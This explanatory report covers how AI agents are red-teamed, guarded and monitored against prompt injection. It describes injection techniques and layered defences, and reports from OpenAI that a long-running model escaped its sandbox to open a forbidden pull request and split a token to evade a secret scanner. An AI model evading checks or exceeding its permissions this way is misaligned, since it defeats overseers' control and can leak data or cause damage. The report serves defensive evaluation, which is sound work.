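They can examine what happened in these experiments, however, because the researchers released 10,796 traces, each from one complete run. The dataset has two parts:

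| Part | Attacks without safeguards | Attacks with safeguards | Additional attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2,596 | 2,600 | 400 | 200 |
| Unsafe content | 2,200 | 2,200 | 400 | 200 |

Another team could score the same traces with a better judge, or use the 400 harmless requests to start studying false alarms. They would need care to reproduce the first experiment, because the 2,596 unprotected runs don't match the 2,310 executions in its description.

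### Other ways to look for weaknesses

Probes need access to an agent's internals, and someone has to write the snapshots by hand. Several other methods require less work or examine different parts of the system. The open-source scanner garak (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024) sends hostile prompts to a system from outside, as does Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT (*PyRIT*, 2024). Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, June 2026) also examines the software around the agent. Another method is to run the agent in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but its actions have no effect.

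The table applies each method to the shop's refund agent.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probes inside the workflow | A command in a product description changes the refund request, even though the reply to the customer looks normal | Whether an attacker could get the command into the description; any threat without a snapshot |
| garak and PyRIT | A customer's message makes the agent reveal its instructions or write something forbidden | A wrong refund that the agent's reply doesn't mention, unless the team adds a check of the database |
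| AI-Infra-Guard | A known flaw in the server software, a malicious tool description, or access to other customers' orders through the chat | A missing refund limit; a command that arrives in a real tool result |
| Shadow mode | Wrong amounts in ordinary cases; false alarms from a guard model | Attacks that nobody tries during the trial; what happens after an action takes effect |

**garak and PyRIT.** In garak, a "probe" is a set of prompts that tests for one weakness, which differs from the AI-Q study's use of the word. Some probes ask for malware, some hide commands in encoded text or invisible characters, and others try to make the model repeat its training data. A single run can send thousands of prompts. The scanner can also vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, and can use another model to reply to the target over several turns.

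Programs called detectors then score the replies. The simplest look for telltale words, while others use trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors recognise only the signs they are programmed to find.

Detectors that check only replies are poorly suited to agents that take actions. Such a detector may record a successful defence when the refund agent pays $10,000 and then politely says it can't discuss the order. It may also report a breach when the agent claims to have paid but the policy engine blocked the payment. A tester needs to check the tool calls or the database to find out whether the money was paid.

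Generic prompts are another limitation. Ghosh and colleagues regard fixed collections of attacks as a baseline check, since attacks that aren't tailored to an agent's job can fail and make it seem safer than it is. For example, a standard request for malware wouldn't reveal much about a refund agent. A fixed scan is still useful because it is easy to repeat after each model change and can catch old problems that have returned.

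PyRIT is a flexible toolkit for specialists who want to automate their own attacks. Microsoft's red team has used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of the company's Copilot products. This shows that professionals find it useful, but does not show what share of flaws it detects. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), automation lets a team repeat tests often enough to estimate how likely a failure is.

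**AI-Infra-Guard.** Yang and colleagues argue that one kind of test can't cover an entire agent, because different flaws require different evidence. They divide the agent and its surroundings into four layers and use the cheapest adequate method for each:

1. Infrastructure: fixed rules identify the server software and compare its version with a list of known vulnerabilities. The list has 1,443 rules for 75 AI components.
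2. Tools and skills: a language model reads their code and descriptions to look for hidden commands, stolen credentials or ways for an outsider to run a program.
3. Agent behaviour: an attacking agent holds a conversation with the deployed agent and reacts to its replies.
4. Model: the software sends harmful requests in many disguises, and a judge measures how often the model complies. The collection has about 7,250 requests.

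The first two layers can reveal problems that no conversation would expose, such as a server that anyone can use without logging in. Some results are weaker evidence than others. For example, 87 of the vulnerability rules raise a warning whenever any version of a component is present, so a team has to check whether the problem affects its own installation.

The third layer is the most similar to the AI-Q study. Four attackers work in parallel, trying to extract secrets, misuse tools, plant commands in documents and reach other people's data. Each starts with a simple request, escalates only if the agent refuses, and stops looking for a particular flaw after finding it once. This limits the number of attempts, but the results show only that a flaw exists, not how often it occurs.

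Some checks are more objective than a judge's opinion. To test whether an agent will open an address that an attacker chooses, the software prompts it to fetch a page containing a secret word and reports a flaw only if the word appears in the agent's reply.

The test for planted commands is less realistic. The attacker pastes a supposed document into its own chat message and asks the agent to summarise it, so the command reaches the model in a user message rather than a tool result. In the shop, this would bypass any filter on product descriptions, and the model might respond differently to a command from a user. AI-Q's injection probes put the text where a poisoned source would put it, but they need access to the agent's code.

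Yang and colleagues tested the skill scanner on a benchmark of 5,520 cases that they built themselves. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner detected 99.7 per cent of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of the harmless ones. With GPT 5.5, it detected 99.0 per cent but wrongly flagged 18.7 per cent. They give no comparable figures for the conversations with agents, so it isn't clear how many flaws those conversations miss.

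**Shadow mode** runs an agent on real inputs and records its decisions without carrying them out. This avoids a weakness of invented tests, which can leave out things that matter in practice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that deployed agents combine information from many sources over time, which a written scenario can hardly reproduce.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running new controllers for safety-critical systems in shadow mode after simulated tests and before a limited release. In shadow mode, the existing controller keeps running the system while the new one only logs its choices, so a bad choice does no damage. This advice is for controllers that learn by trial and error, such as those in communication networks, but language-model agents raise some extra difficulties.

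In the shop, employees would keep handling refunds while the agent recorded what it would have paid. If an employee refunds $126.65 after the restocking deduction and the agent would have paid $149, the team has found a mistake that an attack test might not cover. The shop could test a guard model the same way. The guard would mark the customer messages it would have blocked, and employees could count how many were harmless before the shop let it block any.

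An agent's next step usually depends on the result of its last one, so if the software blocks a database write, it still has to give the agent an answer. A false confirmation lets the agent continue, but the rest of the run is then partly a simulation. Conversations have a similar problem because the customer answers the employee's questions, not the ones the agent would have asked.

Blocking only the obvious actions may not prevent harm. An agent that can still open web pages could send private data to an attacker inside a web address, so the shop would need to restrict the agent's network access as well as its refund tool.

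Shadow mode is also a poor test of resistance to attack. The agent faces only the attacks that arrive during the trial, and fraudsters have little reason to refine a trick against an agent that never replies or pays. A trial without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist attacks once it can issue refunds.

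## Testing safeguards against fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers compare safeguards by running the same attacks against the same agent with different safeguards switched on, because shadow mode can't show which ones resist attack best. They also check how much legitimate work the agent still completes.

### How AgentDojo compares safeguards

Many of these comparisons use AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to score CaMeL and FIDES. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, messaging, travel and banking environments, each with working tools and invented data. It includes 97 tasks a user might set, such as paying the bill in a file, and 27 goals an attacker might have, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases: 240 for office work, 105 for messaging,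 140 for travel and 144 for banking.

In each case, the attacker's text is inside something the agent has to read, such as an email or a web page. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the environment to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that works on the agent might work on the judge too.

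AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two utility scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful, so it reflects damage that the attack success rate misses. For example, if a planted command makes the refund agent give up halfway, an honest customer doesn't get a refund even though the attacker gains no money.

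In the first comparison, on GPT-4o, the most effective safeguard was a tool filter. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and the software withholds the rest. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, from 47.7 per cent in one set of runs without safeguards. It works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17 per cent of the test cases, the tools for the task are also enough for the attack. The refund agent has this problem because the attacker wants to use the same tool that every honest refund requires.

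Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a small classifier that scans tool results and stops the agent if it detects an injection. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed considerably fewer tasks.

An average over AgentDojo depends heavily on the mix of cases. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the messaging environment, while attacks with one of the travel goals never succeeded. The 629 cases also share only 27 attack goals, so they aren't independent. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes outside text with instructions that the agent ought to follow, and so penalises a safeguard that ignores all instructions in outside text.

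### Two guard models in LlamaFirewall

Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall combines two guard models. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks users' messages and tool results for signs of an attack. AlignmentCheck uses a large model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested the guards alone and together on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models.

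| Guard models | Attack success rate | Share of successful attacks missed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 100% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 43% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 16% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 10% | 42.7% |

The third column, derived from the second, gives the share of attacks that worked on the unprotected agents and would still have worked with the guard in place.

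AlignmentCheck blocks more attacks than PromptGuard 2, but it also blocks more legitimate tasks. Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck lowers the task completion rate by only another 0.4 percentage points. Together, the guards stop about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. For the refund agent, that could mean an employee has to handle about one in ten honest customers.

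The guards also differ in speed. PromptGuard 2 takes about 0.09 seconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre processor. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 seconds to check one step and 1.5 seconds to check the next. Waiting for a check of that length at every step would add about 12 seconds to a ten-step task.

AlignmentCheck's performance also depends on the model it uses. Small Llama models reduced attack success but blocked so much legitimate work that they would be hard to use.

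The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers scanned finished runs instead of testing the guards on live agents. They counted an attack as stopped if either guard raised a flag at any point. A live agent might have recovered from a false alarm, and an attacker might have tried something else after a block. All the attacks also came from a single family, and the researchers acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 may do worse against a wider variety. The recordings include older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The results support using both guards against known attacks, but they can't give a failure rate for a current agent.

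### Tool limits and combined safeguards

An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, even if a guard model misjudges a text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests this idea by splitting one agent into two. The first reads untrusted text but has no tool for sending email, and the second can act.

The researchers ran 22,899 attacks on a single agent, and 649 succeeded (2.8 per cent). When they repeated those 649 attacks on the split version, only two succeeded. None succeeded when the second agent also received a few fixed fields instead of the original text. This is a large reduction for a change that doesn't alter the model or its prompts. But the 649 attacks were chosen because they had worked on the single agent, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the split design would withstand attacks written for it.

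*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a system with three checks that seem to protect against different attacks. Without the check on whether an action suits the agent's job, 39.0 per cent of direct attacks succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time without the check that traces an action to untrusted data, and 8.9 per cent of the time without the check for altered arguments.

The same study shows why a safeguard's response matters as well as its accuracy. When the system could only block, the agent completed none of its tasks under direct attack and 13.3 per cent under indirect attack. When it could discard the injected request and continue with the real one, these figures rose to 85.6 and 66.7 per cent. A refund agent that refuses any message with suspicious content would be safe, but a malicious seller could stop refunds by planting a command in a product description.

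Combined safeguards can run quickly if most of the layers are ordinary software. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combines signed messages between agents, filtering at each handover, limited privileges and a detector for unusual behaviour. Together, these cut the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent across 14 types of attack with 50 examples each. In a workflow where six agents exchange 15 messages, they added 0.225 seconds to a 4.8-second run.

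Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On AgentDojo, one version of the training reduced the success rate of a type of attack not included in the training from 46.2 to 3.6 per cent, while benign utility fell from 61.9 to 59.8 per cent.

These numbers don't show which approach is better, because each test used different agents and attacks. An organization choosing between a guard model and tool restrictions would need to test both on its own agent.

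### Removing one layer at a time

The usual way to measure each layer's contribution is to switch it off and count the extra attacks that get through. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that this method can give the wrong answer.

Barbican is a gateway that checks text passing between a model and its tools. The group that built it also ran the study. Pattern rules and a comparison with known categories of attack handle the clear cases. A calibration stage sets the thresholds for borderline cases, which go to a small neural classifier. If a case is still unresolved, the gateway blocks it. The gateway also has a memory of attack patterns and a set of handwritten rules that send suspicious inputs for review.

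The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway, half of them malicious, and repeated the test with one part switched off at a time.

| Version of the gateway | Malicious prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.7% | 4.2% |
| Without the neural classifier | 75.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the memory of attack patterns | 78.6% | 2.5% |
| Without the calibration stage | 74.2% | 3.7% |
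| Without the handwritten review rules | 73.2% | 4.0% |

The memory blocks 258 more malicious prompts but also 206 more harmless ones, so whether it is worth keeping depends on how serious a false alarm is.

The classifier appears to catch 673 malicious prompts that would otherwise get through. To check this, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş left it in place but replaced all its answers with "malicious". Only 12 decisions changed, all for the better. When they replaced every answer with "benign", the gateway missed 140 more attacks. The classifier's answers could therefore affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions.

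Most of the classifier's apparent benefit came from the rule that blocks unresolved cases. Switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions, but it also meant the rule no longer applied to 7,453 borderline prompts, so the experiment removed two safeguards at once. When the researchers switched off the classifier but kept those prompts in review, 135 decisions changed. Under the gateway's own procedure for a missing classifier, 12 changed. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made hardly any difference, because its answer seldom decided the outcome under the surrounding rules.

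A shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its refund agent sends doubtful requests to a guard model and refuses any that remain unresolved. If the shop tests the agent without the guard and lets the doubtful requests through, it may credit the expensive guard model with stopping attacks that would also have been stopped by simply refusing every doubtful request.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also looked at how the designers of 19 layered defences had evaluated them. Sixteen measured the layers by removing or isolating them, but only one stated fully what happened to the inputs that a removed layer would have handled. Published figures for the value of a single layer therefore deserve some caution.

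The Barbican study is limited because about 82 per cent of its prompts came from the group's own generator. It also classified prompts without running an agent, so it can't show how many attacks would have led to a harmful action or how many tasks an agent would have completed.

A strong first layer can also leave the later ones untested. In *MutMem* (2026), an agent with no protection retrieved poisoned memories for 94 of 100 targets. With a signed label on each memory, it retrieved none. Adding a second layer then made no difference, and a third had nothing left to act on. Those two layers might still help if someone forged a label, but the experiment can't show that. A team that wants to rely on a backup has to test it with the first layer switched off.

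### When the attacker adapts

Attackers who can study a safeguard and revise their attempts usually succeed more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

The best-known measurement comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81 per cent.

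The 11 per cent is the success rate of the baseline attack, though some later accounts wrongly describe it as the success rate against a baseline defence. Both figures are for the same model, with no added guard model or policy engine. The comparison therefore shows how much a fixed set of attacks can understate a model's weakness, but not how well any separate safeguard works.

The red teamers developed their attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others. This makes the increase more convincing, because the attacks couldn't succeed just by being fitted to the tasks the red teamers had seen. The attacks also worked in the messaging, travel and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a shop's refund agent in advance.

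Public competitions bring in many more attackers. The company Gray Swan held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for a prize pool of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Each agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow. Automated systems judged the attempts first, and experts from government institutes could decide appeals.

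More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, which counts successes per user session instead of per attempt. On that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent. A refund agent that handles customers' messages well could therefore still be vulnerable to an attack in a product description.

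Participants in the competition got every model to break every type of policy at least once. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per policy, the models broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the policies. After ten attempts, most had broken nearly all of them. Since the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures apply to a well-prepared attacker, not an average one.

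A later competition tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models differed sharply in security and that the more capable ones weren't always more secure. The competition now runs regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

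Both competitions compared models rather than complete blueprints. Their results show how often a person can prompt a model into a forbidden action, but not how often a spending limit or approval step would have stopped the action.

### What developers report about their own models

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results below are for Anthropic's models.

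| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% without safeguards | After 200: 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark from Gray Swan and partners | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark from Gray Swan and partners | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

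The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the first row to Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported by VentureBeat. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark used in the last two rows with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, and published the results itself. Anthropic therefore helped design a test that its own model did well on, but the involvement of outside partners makes the results better evidence than a purely internal test would provide.

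The row for Opus 4.6 is the most useful for judging safeguards because it includes results with and without them. Over 200 attempts, the safeguards reduced the chance of a breach by about a quarter. The setting made a bigger difference, as the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

Opus 5 clearly performs better than Opus 4.8 on the same test. The improvement since Opus 4.5 is harder to measure because Anthropic replaced the older benchmark when its models neared a perfect score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

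Other developers publish fewer results that a buyer could compare. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a low failure rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). VentureBeat's comparison found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, with repeated attempts in some. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

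### The arithmetic of layers and repeated attempts

Suppose the refund agent has three safeguards and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks get past all three safeguards, and each safeguard still misses 10 per cent overall. Among the other 95 per cent of attacks, each safeguard misses about 5.3 per cent. If those errors are independent, only another 0.014 per cent of all attacks get past all three. In total, about 5 per cent of attacks succeed, 50 times as many as before. Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both cases, so a team has to test them together.

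A rough check of the LlamaFirewall results shows that its two guards share some weaknesses, even though PromptGuard 2 reads the incoming text and AlignmentCheck reads the agent's actions. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed about 7 per cent of the attacks that worked on unprotected agents, but they missed 10 per cent. PromptGuard 2 missed 43 per cent of these attacks overall, but 61 per cent of the ones that AlignmentCheck missed.

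Two guards based on similar models may be more likely to miss the same attacks, since models from the same developer tended to share vulnerabilities in the 2025 competition. A refund limit enforced in ordinary code wouldn't have those weaknesses.

Repeated attempts make these differences more serious. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per attempt, this gives the 63 per cent chance over 100 attempts mentioned earlier. An attacker with 100 different attacks has a 9.5 per cent chance of getting through the three safeguards if their errors are independent, and a chance of over 99 per cent with the 5 per cent overlap.

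Real attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt has a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the formula predicts that 38 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, but the formula predicts almost 100. An average can combine attacks that nearly always work with others that nearly always fail, and repeating the second kind adds few successes.

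The formula therefore overestimates the risk from an attacker who keeps sending the same message, and it may underestimate the risk from one who learns from each failure, because the chance of success then increases with every attempt.

Limiting the number of attempts helps in either case. If the shop suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 9.6 per cent chance of success instead of 63 per cent. How well the limit works depends on how well the shop can recognise suspicious requests and stop the same person from opening new accounts.

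### How much of a blueprint these tests cover

Tests of layered designs show that a second safeguard can catch attacks that the first one misses, often with a modest loss of utility. They provide much less evidence about attackers who have studied the whole combination. *PIPETTE* includes adaptive attackers but limits them to about 250 attempts on each of 40 pairs of tasks. According to the paper, a higher limit might produce more successful attacks.

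AgentDojo tests only part of a blueprint. It assumes an honest user, which isn't safe for a refund desk. It starts each task afresh, so it can't test whether a false claim stored in memory causes a wrong refund a month later. It also doesn't include a malicious plugin or an employee who has to approve payments. Of the risks on OWASP's list, it mainly tests goal hijack and tool misuse, for which most of the blueprints already have specific safeguards.

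Tests of a whole blueprint are rare. The AI-Q experiment measured several safeguards together on one workflow, but didn't separate their effects or let attackers adapt to them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) analyses a design closer to a full blueprint, with a policy engine, a monitor, human approval and tracking of untrusted data. However, the only safeguard it tested on a real model was a warning in the prompt, and that model was very small. The warning reduced the attacker's estimated chance of success over ten attempts from 99.8 to 99.5 per cent. The study assumed a 60 per cent detection rate for its detector.

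A better test would record both what the model tries to do and what the system allows. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes one case in which the model complied with every attack, but the software around it blocked every resulting action. A test of the model alone would show total failure, and a test of outcomes alone would not show that the agent's safety depended entirely on that software.

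For the refund agent, such a test could use the same determined attackers against the complete system and against versions with one safeguard disabled. Some attackers would pose as customers and others as sellers. The shop would record wrong payments in the database, legitimate refunds completed, mistaken approvals by employees, and delays. It would also need to specify what happens to a request when the safeguard that normally handles it is disabled.

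## Monitoring agents while they run, and what deployed systems report

In a test, the shop knows which messages are attacks because its own testers wrote them. Real customers' messages aren't labelled, so once the refund agent is in service, the shop has to judge from the agent's behaviour whether something has gone wrong. Runtime monitoring means checking that behaviour while the agent operates, to alert someone or to pause or stop the agent.

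### From a trace to an alert

A monitor works from the agent's trace, which for an honest refund might contain these entries:

1. The customer writes that an order arrived damaged.
2. The agent calls the order tool, which returns the price, $149, and the customer's name.
3. The agent runs a Python calculation, which returns 149.
4. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and the database confirms the write.
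5. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

Qi and colleagues also recommend recording versions, so that an investigator can reproduce the run, and removing personal details where privacy requires it. Without names, however, an investigator can't tell from the trace that the agent sent one customer's address to another customer. The shop could replace each name with a consistent code so that investigators can still tell customers apart.

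The monitor then needs something to compare the trace with:

- **Fixed rules.** The monitor flags any refund above the order price, or any call to a tool that the task doesn't need. A rule gives the same answer every time, but only for problems that someone foresaw.
- **Normal behaviour.** Software learns what typical runs look like and flags departures from them. If the agent usually pays 40 refunds a day, a day with 300 stands out. A faulty batch of lamps could also produce 300 honest refunds, though, and a thief who takes a little each day may never stand out.
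- **The intended course of the task.** The monitor compares the agent's calls with what the user asked for, as the evaluator agent in NVIDIA's framework does. This can reveal a harmful step that no rule covers, but it usually depends on a language model's judgement.

When the monitor finds a mismatch, it can respond in several ways, from mild to severe.

| Response | What happens to the refund agent | Drawback |
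|---|---|---|
| Alert | An employee gets a message while the agent carries on | The harm may be complete before anyone reads the message |
| Pause | The agent waits while an employee reads the trace | An honest customer waits too |
| Read-only mode | The agent can look up orders but can't pay refunds | It can still reveal what it reads |
| Rollback | Software reverses the agent's recent database writes | It can't recall an email |
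| Stop | The software ends the run and withdraws the agent's access | Work may remain half finished |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes a combination of these responses in the company's coding agent. A classifier reviews risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present.

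### Checks before an action and detection after it

Checking tool calls before they run delays harmless ones too. Detecting harmful actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but it comes too late if nobody can undo them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example involving a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better method. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a pull request, a public proposal to change code on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened a pull request with the method. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

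Detecting an attack afterwards can also fail because the log looks normal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, notes that if a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, although this adds delay.

Isolation can make monitoring harder too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. The security software that companies install on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

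Reversible actions need less protection in advance. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the user's project without running the classifier, because the user can review the changes through version control. The refund agent could add a note to an order and have it checked later, but a payment or an email containing an address needs a check first.

### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose a customer reports a damaged item and the refund agent refunds the full $149 price. Later in the conversation, the customer asks to cancel the same order, and the agent refunds another $149, bringing the total to $298. A rule that checks each refund separately allows both because neither exceeds the order price.

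A policy engine could prevent this if the developer gave it a record of earlier refunds, like the session history in Tallam's architecture. This works well here because the shop can state the rule as a limit on total refunds.

In a harder case, OpenAI's long-running model noticed while working on a problem that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's server. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

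OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs.

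To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It doesn't report the number of replays, the detection rate or the false positive rate. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, so the comparison with the original runs is less exact.

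One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Rating severity by outcome can make a dangerous action look minor, so it would be better to rate an action by what it could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reports that it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the count might not include circumventions that the monitor missed. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that logging designed for actions started by people may be inadequate for long workflows with several sub-agents.

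### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of these 10,094 alerts is real, and at two minutes per alert, one person would need about 336 hours to read them all.

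With a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms along with the 95 real ones, so about half the alerts would be real. In this example, reducing false alarms helps the reviewers far more than catching the last five harmful actions would.

Anthropic's auto mode tries to reduce false alarms by running its classifier in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. The table applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same imaginary million actions. The miss rates are for cases where the agent exceeded what the user wanted.

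| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but allows ten more harmful actions. Nobody knows whether 100 harmful actions in a million is realistic for Claude Code, and if they were more common, a larger share of alerts would be real. But the calculation explains why auto mode sends each block back to the agent instead of to a person, who would have to read 50 alerts to find a real one and would probably stop reading carefully.

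False alarms also make some reports of success hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at the software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, false alarms alone would produce that result if a typical session had about 26 tool calls. Someone would have to check a sample of the blocks to know whether they were useful.

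### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures on agents in live use, mostly coding agents. Each company measured its own products, and the results below cover both ordinary work and invented dangerous scenarios.

Until recently, both companies' coding agents relied heavily on users to approve commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that restricts which files Claude Code can change and which servers it can contact. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with free network access could send out secret keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network. In internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic gives no sample size, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

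**Automatic approval in Codex.** *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic review in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In what the paper calls an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

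This saves time, but the snapshot can't show how safe the system is, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests that users had approved, but some users may have approved dangerous actions without reading them, so this figure can't show how safe the system is either.

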